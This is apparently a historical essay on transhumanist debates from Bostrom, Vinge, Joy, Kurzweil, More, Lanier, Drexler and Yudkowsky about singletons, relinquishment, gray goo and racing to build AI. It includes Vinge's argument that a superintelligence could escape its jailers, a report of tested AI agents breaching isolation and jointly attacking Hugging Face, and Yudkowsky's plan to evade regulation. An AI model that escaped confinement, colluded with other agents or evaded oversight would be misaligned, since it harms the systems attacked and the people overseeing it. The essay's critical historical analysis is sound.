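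A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) stressed that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. In the 2004 paper he acknowledged that creating one might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. In a 2008 essay on totalitarianism, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that free countries weaken dictatorships by showing their subjects and leaders that a better life is possible, so an oppressive world government could last because there would be no free countries outside it.

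More's principles amount to another objection, although he wrote them before Bostrom's paper. He denied that any group of experts could "understand and control the endless complexity of an economy and society". In October 1998, he announced in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More 1998) that he had replaced the principle of "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society", which left more room for hierarchical institutions as long as people were free to leave them.

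Bostrom answered part of this by saying that his singleton need not plan everyone's life. It could permit experiments and step in only if they turned dangerous. But it would have to ensure that no challenge to its constitution ever succeeded, and nobody could leave, because there would be nowhere else to go. Max More also wanted people to be able to try rival solutions and discard those that failed, but a singleton that had chosen the wrong values could be very hard to remove.

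The tax would also be hard to apply, because officials would have to know which minds were conscious, and a mind that was not conscious would have a financial reason to claim feelings it lacked.

Finally, the authority would have to enforce its laws across interstellar distances for millions of years. Bostrom considered this "at root a technical problem". He suggested giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to build the same desire into all its descendants. This desire would have to survive every later change in their minds, and no one knew how to build a mind with such lasting goals.

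## Who saw obsolescence as a danger, and what did they propose?

Vernor Vinge and Bill Joy both feared what would happen to ordinary people once machines surpassed them, but they proposed different remedies. Vinge believed nobody could stop the Singularity, so he hoped people would make themselves more intelligent and take part in it. Joy thought there was still time to stop and asked people to give up whole lines of research. He called this relinquishment, and his critics attacked it much harder than they attacked his account of the danger.

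### Vinge's warning

Vinge subtitled his 1993 essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", but he was not at all sure that people would. He repeated Drexler's suggestion that governments with molecular nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. He was more disturbed by the possibility that people would live on as dependants of greater minds, and he asked readers to think of the different ways humans treat animals. He wrote that some of the minds posthumans kept for their own uses might seem very human, yet have a one-sided dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993.

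The only protection Vinge could suggest for such minds was a rule he remembered from Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He called it a "wonderful, paradoxical idea" but found it hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it, since inferiors can't repay kindness or punish cruelty. The rule might still appeal to a mind that expected to meet a stronger one, but only if the stronger mind would know and care how it had treated its inferiors.

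Vinge's imagined prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, has only what he called "weak superhumanity", because a sped-up human mind is still a human mind. He expected real superintelligences to differ in kind. A sped-up dog's mind could go through a thousand years of "doggy living" without reaching a human insight. Human jailers might be as far behind their prisoner as the dog is behind us, and they can't block an escape route they can't think of. They could cut off all communication, but then they couldn't use the machine's results, as Drexler's plan required.

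He objected to built-in rules because rivals would prefer machines without them. An agreement among competitors would weaken that objection, but he thought progress would continue even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of it.

He did think people could influence how the Singularity began, because small actions can set off very large changes. He preferred to start with humans because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in them. He suggested teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, computer access away from a desk, and direct links to the nervous system. He thought that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely.

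Much of this has happened. Phones let people use computers away from a desk, and implants now let some paralysed people type. Kasparov played the first prominent match between human-computer chess teams in 1998, and for some years a good player with a program could beat the program alone. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, so in chess, at least, working with machines only delayed human obsolescence.

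Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he admitted that it was not. Enhancing individuals could create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. In the best future he could imagine, humans became their own successors and treated unaltered humans well, perhaps even letting them feel like the masters of godlike slaves. The unaltered humans would still be obsolete, because they would only appear to be in control.

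### How Joy became alarmed

Joy, who had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and co-founded Sun Microsystems, came to the subject late. He had never felt that he was building an intelligent machine. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar after a technology conference in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil joined them and resumed the argument he and Searle had been having on stage. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle said this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and reading it made him more uneasy.

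The passage that troubled Joy most describes a future in which machines do everything better than people. People let them make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make. The machines are then in control without having seized power or been handed it, and turning them off would "amount to suicide". If a small elite keeps control instead, everyone else becomes superfluous. The elite might kill them, let their numbers dwindle, or keep them contented, like domestic animals.

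Kurzweil revealed only on the next page of his book that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He was right to judge the argument separately from the man who made it. Jan Kulveit and several colleagues made a similar argument in much more detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

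Kaczynski's passage is weakest where it moves from relying on machines to having to accept whatever they decide. Airline passengers rely completely on pilots but keep some control, because they can tell whether planes crash and can choose another airline. People could keep similar control over machines as long as they could tell good results from bad ones. Kaczynski assumed they would lose this ability, which is plausible for very complex decisions but not inevitable.

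Joy found more support in Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec had written that when a land bridge joined the Americas, mammals from the north displaced almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would displace people too, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. The biology is doubtful, because most of South America's marsupial predators seem to have died out before their northern counterparts arrived. But the economic argument doesn't depend on the biology, since people who own nothing and whose work has no value can't pay for land that someone else wants. Joy also quoted Moravec's hope that taxes on the robots could support people, "perhaps for a long while", but still took Moravec's view to be that humans "clearly face extinction".

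Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Over dinner, Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Gradual change would avoid a sudden shock, but people can also get used to losing something important. Joy thought that people who downloaded their minds into machines would probably lose their humanity, and he wrote that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

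Joy had expected computer chips to stop improving in about 2010. In 1999 a physicist told him that researchers could now make electronic components from single molecules, and he concluded that computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030. That implies twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every 18 months. Joy had already made the same forecast, but for 2029, in a short talk in October 1999, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*. Molecular electronics did not mature as he expected, but manufacturers kept improving ordinary silicon chips.

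### Why Joy thought these technologies were different

Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier weapons because their products could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot can become many. A device that copied itself every hour would have about a million descendants after twenty hours and a billion after thirty, if it did not run out of materials.

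He also thought that far more people would be able to misuse the new technologies. A country needed rare materials and secret information to build a nuclear weapon, and biological and chemical weapons took large programmes. Misusing the new technologies would take only knowledge, so a small group or one unbalanced person could do it. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed the old weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit and had no reason to publicise the dangers.

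Joy's warning has found the most support in genetics. In 2002 scientists in New York State built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The work required trained people and a proper laboratory, but nothing rare or secret. The evidence from terrorism is more reassuring. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a great deal of money and several trained scientists, but its attempts to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed because the work took skill and practice as well as knowledge.

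Joy worried less about programs that copy themselves, which in his view could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. That now looks too mild, since in 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. This matters for AI too, because an AI system is software and could multiply on other people's computers without needing robot factories.

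### The case for relinquishment

Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Neither estimate is a measurement, but Joy's argument did not depend on a precise number, because even a much smaller risk would justify giving up a good deal.

Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. People could colonise space, but most of them would stay behind, and the colonists might take their problems with them. Engineers could also build shields, such as Drexler's proposed immune system of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy feared that this system might attack the living world it was supposed to protect, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He saw relinquishment as the remaining option, which meant limiting the most dangerous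 technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Joy thought the history of the atomic bomb showed why people should stop early. The physicists at Los Alamos began work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb, but they continued after Germany surrendered. They went ahead with the first test even though one calculation had put the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere at three in a million. Joy quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the United States used the bomb because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". In 1946 the United States proposed to put nuclear technology under international control, but the plan failed, and within ten years both superpowers had hydrogen bombs.

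Joy's hopeful example was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally in 1969 and an international convention banned in 1972. He explained that the weapons would have taken enormous effort to invent, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer without them. Part of this reasoning applies well to AI, because training a powerful model is very expensive but copying one costs almost nothing.

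But the precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union cheated, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States came to no harm from its restraint, but it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its generals had never found germs very useful. It also gave up only the weapons, while its scientists continued to study dangerous microbes to make vaccines.

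A larger gap in Joy's argument is that it began with machines that make people unnecessary and ended with weapons that kill them. Hardly anyone wants weapons such as anthrax, but Kaczynski's future comes about because people want what the machines offer, so a ban on weapons would not prevent it. To stop people from drifting into dependence, governments would have to forbid machines that work well and harm no one in particular, and Joy gave no example of a country that had done so.

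### Kurzweil and More reply

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the danger and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) disagreed only about how much to relinquish. He rejected giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology, because too many projects were shrinking their products for too many purposes and millions of patients were waiting for new treatments. But he supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would forbid particular dangerous designs and leave the rest of the field alone. Engineers could agree never to build a machine that can reproduce in the natural environment. Or they could build machines that have to get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server, so any that escaped could not multiply.

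Joy never said exactly how much he wanted to give up. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies, which could mean whole fields or a few designs, so he and Kurzweil may have been closer in their views than their readers supposed. The ban on biological weapons fits Kurzweil's narrower proposal better than a broad one. So does the screening now done by many companies that make DNA to order, which check each order against a list of known pathogens and refuse suspicious ones while ordinary research continues.

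Kurzweil's arguments against broader limits are not so consistent. He too quoted Kaczynski, to support the claim that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep only the good. If that were strictly true, fine-grained relinquishment would also be impossible. He must have meant that whole fields depend on one another but particular designs do not. His examples all involved things that copy themselves. He offered no design rule that would stop AI from making people obsolete, perhaps because he expected people to merge with it.

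He drew some comfort from computer viruses, because defences against them had developed alongside the threat. He put the damage they did at far less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers, although he gave no calculation. He expected people to defend themselves much more vigorously against something lethal. They did so in 2020, when scientists designed vaccines against Covid-19 within weeks of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. But testing the vaccines and starting to give them out took most of a year, and by then well over a million people had died. Deaths can't be undone the way an infected computer can be wiped and restarted, so defences against a lethal replicator have to work before it has spread very far.

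Max More was much angrier. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", and complained that Joy had ignored others' years of work on these dangers. He also wrongly wrote that Joy had overheard Kurzweil talking to Moravec (it was Searle) and that Joy never discussed merging with machines (Joy discussed the idea and rejected it).

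More objected on practical grounds that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that offered wealth, health and military power. If only responsible people gave them up, they would disarm themselves and leave the power to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster while also working on defences. These defences were to include "means of limiting runaway independent superintelligent AI", so he took that danger seriously.

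More's ethical objection was that people would die in the meantime. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction of humanity" and thought that delaying a cure was unforgivable. In 2000, about 50 million of the world's six billion people died. If relinquishment had delayed a cure for every cause of death by ten years, about 500 million people would have died during the delay, or 8% of those alive in 2000. Counting only the people then alive, the delay would have been worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 8 percentage points. If that risk was 30%, as Leslie estimated, the delay would have had to remove a little over a quarter of it.

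This is generous to More, because no technology could prevent every death. So his ethical objection depends largely on his practical one. If relinquishment can't work, it would sacrifice lives for no benefit, but if it could work even moderately well, the same concern for human life might favour it. More's one argument that doesn't depend on these numbers was that "mere survival" is not enough and that people should value knowledge and progress even at some risk. People may reasonably accept such a risk for themselves, but risking everyone's survival also imposes it on those who would refuse.

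He advised people to copy Microsoft, which would "embrace and extend" new technologies that threatened it, rather than resist intelligent machines. The comparison was unlucky, because a witness in the American government's case against Microsoft had testified that one executive's version of the slogan had a third part, "extinguish". The strategy also worked because Microsoft was stronger than the companies it embraced, whereas humans trying to absorb a superintelligence would be the weaker party.

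Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to relinquish. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes his point that people still can't say whether cars have been good or bad on balance, so they can hardly judge inventions that don't exist yet. He was right about most inventions, but Joy needed to identify only those whose worst outcome would be irreversible. Nobody has to weigh all the effects of cars to see that cars can't exterminate humanity.

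### Would inspections work?

Joy knew that some people might break a ban. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, in companies and online as well as in laboratories. Scientists would take an oath like the one doctors take, and report colleagues who broke the rules. He accepted that people would lose some privacy and companies some of their secrets.

But inspectors need something to look for. Factories that make fuel for nuclear weapons are large and use unusual equipment, and instruments can detect a nuclear test from the other side of the world. Joy himself had said that the new technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials. If he was right, inspectors might have to search every university laboratory and many private homes. A ban becomes more urgent when individuals can easily misuse a technology, but it also becomes harder to enforce.

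The biological weapons convention that Joy admired soon ran into this difficulty. It has no inspectors, and after diplomats had spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections, the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies. Inspections have worked better for chemical weapons. Inspectors under the 1993 convention regularly visit ordinary chemical plants, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. So inspectors can monitor a commercial industry if governments want them to, at least where production requires factories and large quantities of known ingredients.

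Inspections do not have to be perfect to be worthwhile. Nuclear weapons, whose spread More cited as proof that bans fail, have spread less than President Kennedy feared. In 1963 he thought that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Controls were not the only reason, but they did make secret programmes slower and more expensive. Kurzweil thought a ban would drive research underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation". But underground researchers can't publish, recruit openly, raise money from investors or buy equipment without attracting attention.

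More's comparison with disarmament also fails for some technologies. A country can deter a nuclear attack by having nuclear weapons, but having a deadly virus does not protect anyone from catching one. The responsible side needs vaccines and detectors, which it can keep while giving up the weapon. This may not be possible with superintelligence, because the only adequate defence against a hostile superintelligence might be another superintelligence. More's objection is strongest here, and inspectors would have to find a secret project before it succeeded. Kurzweil thought there was no time to lose: "This is a race, and there is no alternative," he said, as quoted in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003).

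### Two critics who questioned the premises

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, thought Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec were all making the same mistake, which he called "cybernetic totalism" in *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000). Its adherents believe that people are only patterns of information, that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, and that faster computers will bring better software. This makes it easy for them to believe that machines will sweep humanity aside, perhaps around 2020.

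Jaron Lanier's essay divided the transhumanists. Dan Fabulich called it "a fantastically good piece of work" on the Extropians list in September 2000. In the Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, an editor summarized Lanier's argument as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded."

Lanier believed that people can make machines look intelligent by lowering themselves. He pointed out that a computer could pass the Turing test either because it had become cleverer or because the human judge had become less clever. He gave the example of Americans who borrowed money they did not need in order to improve the credit ratings that simple programs calculated for them. On this account, people can become obsolete without any superintelligence, by treating bad software as an authority. This describes well how people can give up control too early, and it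 resembles Kaczynski's story. But it can't explain every success of machines, such as Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, which did not depend on him lowering his standards.

Lanier doubted the forecasts mainly because software was so bad. Ten years earlier his laptop had taken an hour to index its files. In 2000 a far faster laptop needed all night, because it had many more files and could not read its disk quickly enough. Some tasks also grow much faster than the amount of data. Suppose data and processor speed both increase a hundredfold, and the work grows with the square of the data. The computer then has 10,000 times as much work but is only 100 times as fast, so a job that took an hour takes about four days.

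Joy had also spent his career struggling with unreliable software, but he concluded that people would build dangerous machines and fail to control them. Lanier thought they would fail to build such machines at all, and called bad software "the best insurance our species has". Each assumed one kind of failure, but software can also be both powerful enough to do harm and too unreliable to trust, as many of today's AI systems are.

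Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to underestimate long-term progress. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, much more slowly than computing power but still exponentially. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary, while in 2001 a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words. He expected researchers to understand the brain in detail within thirty years and to copy its methods. He also argued that programs which learn, such as neural networks, could become more complex without becoming more fragile.

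Lanier objected that humans had shown no sign of being able to write intelligent software. In a sense they never did write it, because engineers trained neural networks on examples instead. Kurzweil was therefore right about the role of learning, but he also expected engineers to copy a detailed model of the brain. They did not, and researchers still lack such a model.

Lanier also insisted that whatever happens "will be the responsibility of individual people who do specific things". He thought that talk of autonomous machines excused their makers. His moral claim is sound, and it is a good answer to Moravec's idea that progress is inflicted on people. Lanier also believed that humans will stay in control, but his claim about responsibility does not show this, because someone who releases a deadly virus is entirely responsible for it and still can't undo the release.

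The science-fiction writer David Brin questioned a different premise, that the successors would not be human. In a 1998 comment on Vinge's Singularity, he asked whether people could design far more capable artificial beings "to think of themselves as human", or whether humans would become obsolete. He compared this to being a parent who wants the children to do better and finds it poignant to imagine them living almost like gods.

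Brin's idea goes further than Moravec's claim that the machines would be our children, because it would require their designers to act on it. A machine that considered itself human might feel loyal to human history and want human art and customs to continue. But it might not be kind to the humans already alive, since people who never doubted their own humanity have driven others off their land and killed them. The belief alone would not make the machine conscious, either. Designers would also have to give it concern for existing people, which would matter more than its human identity to anyone hoping to survive.

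### Relinquishment and the calls of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment.

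Like Joy, Amodei asked competitors to hold back together and let outsiders check on them, but he asked them to control the pace of AI rather than give up a field of knowledge. Joy's company sold computers and was not trying to build superintelligence, so he had little power to stop anyone. Amodei and Altman run two of the leading AI companies and could slow their own work. They also have a commercial interest in rules that would restrain their rivals, which is a reason to examine their proposals carefully but not to assume they are insincere.

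The evidence has changed even more since Joy wrote, when he relied on forecasts, novels and the history of nuclear weapons. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The barriers failed to contain agents that were far from superintelligent, although one failure does not prove Vinge's claim that confinement can never work.

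Inspectors would also have an easier task than Joy expected, because the most advanced AI needs enormous facilities. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists the largest one in operation at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor and far too much to hide in a college laboratory. Inspectors lose this advantage once training is finished, because a thief could copy the model onto much smaller machines.

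More's objection has lasted better than Joy's proposal. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This policy, adopted seven months before Amodei's essay, reflects the fear of disarming alone. A binding agreement could remove that fear, but governments have not made one. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that provides for outside auditors. According to *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, September 2026), the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that ignored it would keep any lead it gained.

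## Why did fear of nanotechnology become a reason to hurry AI?

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous kinds of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was more likely than anything else to kill everyone, but he was sure nobody could stop it. Between 1998 and 2001 he argued that humanity's best hope was therefore to build a superintelligent AI first.

### Assemblers, abundance and gray goo

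The hopes and the fears both rested on a calculation in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. His assemblers would build objects molecule by molecule, and he called a system that could build a complete copy of itself a replicator. A replicator that contained a billion atoms and placed a million atoms per second would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly as long as a bacterium takes. In ten hours the number of replicators would double 36 times, so one would become about 69 billion. Drexler calculated that they would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two, if they had not run out of raw material long before.

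If people kept control of the replicators, nearly everything would become cheap, because factories could build more factories from common materials with hardly any labour. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology. The Institute hoped for building materials with fifty times the strength-to-weight ratio of titanium, new medical methods, the development of space and perhaps "widespread material abundance for all the Earth's people".

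If people lost control, replicators might consume the biosphere. Crops store about 1% of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them, while solar cells of the 1980s captured more than 10%. Drexler warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than those cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists called this danger the gray goo problem. Drexler remarked that goo able to wipe out life might still be less inspiring than crabgrass, so it could outcompete living things without being valuable.

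In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas later estimated how fast gray goo could spread, given that machines give off heat when they take living matter apart and rebuild it. He assumed about 100 megajoules for every kilogram and calculated that goo would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if it was to warm the planet by no more than 4°C. Faster goo would run hotter, so people would notice it sooner. Nobody has built such machines, but his figures suggest that Drexler's "matter of days" was too short and that defenders who kept watch would have some time to respond.

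Drexler proposed several defences, starting with sealed laboratories for the first experiments. These tiny containers would let out only information and would destroy their contents if anyone tried to open them. Later, people would need active shields, the artificial immune system that Joy thought might attack the living world. These defensive machines would be stationed everywhere. They would have an advantage over goo because factories could build them, while goo has to carry everything it needs to copy itself.

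The shields would have to be in place before anyone attacked, so Drexler wanted a group of cooperating democracies to develop assemblers first and use their lead to build defences. His plan already involved a race between governments to develop the same technology.

### Guidelines for careful engineers

Members of the Foresight Institute discussed regulation throughout the 1990s. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the discussion back to Drexler's book and to an engineer named Forrest, who thought interested parties could agree on standards for safe designs, safe procedures and tests for hazardous assemblers. Nanotechnologists outlined guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, according to Jacobstein's *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*.

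The June 2000 draft ruled out any artificial replicator that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Kurzweil offered Joy the same rule as an example of fine-grained relinquishment. Engineers could use the central server he suggested, and could also make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature.

They would also have to prevent evolution, since a replicator that copied itself with small errors might eventually produce one that could live in the wild. Supporters of the guidelines argued that evolution was much easier to prevent in machines than in bacteria, whose ancestors survived partly because they could change. An engineer can make a machine check its copied instructions and stop working if it finds an error, so that copying errors don't lead to new varieties.

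These are sensible precautions against accidents, but the guidelines were voluntary, and someone who wanted a weapon would have no reason to follow them. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) still described new technologies as "double-edged swords" and wrote that developers must accept responsibility for managing the risks. People on the Extropians list were arguing about those who would refuse that responsibility.

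### Could defence keep up with attack?

Yudkowsky entered this dispute as an enthusiast for technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled noticing in 1997 or 1998 that other enthusiasts were saying foolish things about how easy nanotechnology would be to manage. Some spoke of diamond walls that no attacker could breach. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that attack had been stronger than defence since 1945. He wrote that he had thought only of individual lives before the argument, but by its end had realised that the survival of intelligent life was at stake.

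This memory is ten years old, but the archive supports part of it. In a post to the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg on 9 January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) described a debate in which he had said that nobody had proposed an active shield that could withstand nuclear weapons. Someone answered, "That's not fair." Yudkowsky thought the people at Foresight were naive because they would publish their discoveries and someone else would use them to seize power.

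Yudkowsky had given his reasons in more detail four days earlier, when he called active shields "a pipe dream". He accepted that they might stop assemblers that had gone wrong, but expected military "red goo", or replicators designed as weapons, to defeat them every time. He thought nuclear deterrence would not help either. A country could develop nanotechnological weapons with less visible preparation than nuclear ones, would gain more by using them, and would have a better chance of destroying an enemy's weapons in a first strike. Nuclear powers that felt threatened might then attack before their rivals were ready.

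The argument about deterrence is much stronger than the one about diamond. Nuclear-armed countries have avoided nuclear war partly because none could be sure of destroying all of another's weapons in one attack. A technology that removed this uncertainty would be very dangerous even if it were less destructive than a hydrogen bomb. But Foresight had not ignored the problem. The physicist Mark Gubrud presented *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the only analysis Yudkowsky considered "halfway sane", at Foresight's own conference in 1997.

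Billy Brown, another subscriber, argued on 7 December that no group would ever get so far ahead of the others (Brown 1998). He expected even a fairly specialised assembler to have more parts than a space shuttle, so designing one would be a huge problem for humans and progress would come in "baby steps". If he was right, each new weapon would give its owner only a small advantage, and defenders would have time to study it. His argument would fail once AI could do the designing, but that could hardly happen if nanotechnology came well before AI.

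### "To beat the nanotechnologists"

Brown was replying to one of the earliest surviving statements of the race argument. Yudkowsky had said he was in a hurry "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". If nuclear war did not come in 2000, he expected gray goo a few years later. He saw no point in trying to slow nanotechnology, because that would only leave it to Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build the first assembler.

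Yudkowsky also asked whether Brown really trusted humans more than AIs. He said he might trust himself and two others, but he would trust an AI over any of them. Brown trusted no single being with unlimited power. He thought people would be safer if many individuals of nearly equal strength went through the Singularity together and could restrain one another.

By his later account, Yudkowsky was already planning to build AI as fast as possible when he noticed the danger of nanotechnology, and he kept the plan "with a different reason". He now regards this as a failure to reconsider. In his letter of November 1996, he had already welcomed the end of human history without mentioning gray goo as a reason to hurry, which is consistent with that account. His earlier plan helps explain why he examined some premises of the nanotechnology argument so little, but it does not show that the argument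 was wrong, since people can find good arguments for what they already want to do.

Yudkowsky's main fear also changed. By 27 November 1999, he was "not worried about grey goo", because he thought any half-sane designer could prevent it. He feared what he called nanowar. After reading about the two world wars, he had become convinced that governments would build the weapons and then use them. A subscriber signing as Spike wrote that the idea of beating nanotechnology with AI had sounded absurd to him at first but "grows on one".

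### A 70% chance of extinction?

In a 1999 passage preserved in den Otter's reply of 25 March, Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". This implies at least a 70% chance of failure from all causes, and he thought hostile superintelligence was one of the main ones. People have since reported the 70% as his estimate of the chance of extinction from nanotechnology, which is not quite what he said.

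In the same discussion, he gave a clue to how the 70% divides. In a passage quoted by Brown, he called humanity's treatment by the Powers, the list's name for superintelligences that humans could not resist, "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He thought good treatment by the Powers was far more likely than all the other happy outcomes combined. If the chance of survival was 30% and nearly all of it depended on the Powers, humanity must have had about a 60% chance of surviving long enough to face them. The 70% would then consist of a 40% chance of earlier disasters, mainly nanowar, and a 30% chance of death at the hands of the Powers. These figures are only a reconstruction, because he said the true chance of survival was probably below 30% and he may not have worked it out this way.

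The dates in his post explain his urgency better than the percentage. He thought the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to become a Power was 2020, but he expected nanowar before 2015. At best, his own AI project, Elisson, could succeed by 2006, while nanowar might come as early as 2003. On these estimates, nanowar would come before AI unless someone sped up AI development.

Den Otter instead wanted to leave for Mars before the trouble started and continue research on uploading there. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which he called "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated the Powers. He wanted to transcend before any AI did, so he thought a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity.

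Yudkowsky answered the same day that a self-sufficient Mars colony was impractical and that uploading would come too late. He estimated that no human could become a Power before 2025, and that 2040 was more realistic, because the change required far better nanotechnology than one person would need to destroy the world. He reasoned that goo would certainly eat people, whereas a Power might be kind. He concluded that people should build an AI Power as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

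That conclusion follows if the alternative is nearly certain death, just as a patient who will die without an operation should accept even a 10% chance of surviving it. But the patient should first confirm the diagnosis, and den Otter and Brown had both questioned whether the alternative was that deadly.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky (1999) turned the argument into a programme in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he revised in 2000. He set 2010 as the target for a seed AI but preferred 2005. These dates were the probable deadline for beating "other, more destructive technologies into play", and he stressed that they were not the most likely dates.

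Yudkowsky derived the deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive if work on it continued at its current rate and no other breakthrough interfered. Drexler had suggested 2015 for nanotechnology in a 1995 *Wired* article. Yudkowsky gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and an even chance of arriving by 2012, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of recent discoveries and investment. He estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. He thought AI could close its ten-year gap with nanotechnology because programmers could speed it up fairly cheaply, but that uploading could not close its thirty-year gap.

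Under the Plan, volunteers would develop the AI's basic design in the open, as others had developed the Linux operating system. Companies would pay for further progress because the early versions would help programmers find errors and write software more cheaply. Eventually the AI would improve itself on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky thought the project could start with about $100,000 and run for three years on $300,000.

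The Plan also proposed a Singularity Institute to raise money and employ developers. By the time Yudkowsky founded it with others in July 2000, he believed a small private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources, so he dropped his plans for open-source development and an AI industry.

The race against nanotechnology made outside control of AI look dangerous. Yudkowsky hoped politicians would not interfere. He wanted to oppose regulation and, if that failed, evade it, perhaps by moving the project to Australia or China. Anyone who believed that a delay could kill six billion people would have reason to think this way, but evading regulation would also have excluded the outsiders most likely to notice a mistake.

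He wrote that if AI advanced this quickly, it could put enormous stress on the economy, and "ultraproductivity" would then mean mass unemployment. For the next ten years, he wanted to speed up uses of AI that would help people adapt, such as teaching, and avoid those that would replace large numbers of workers. He expected the problem to disappear after the Singularity.

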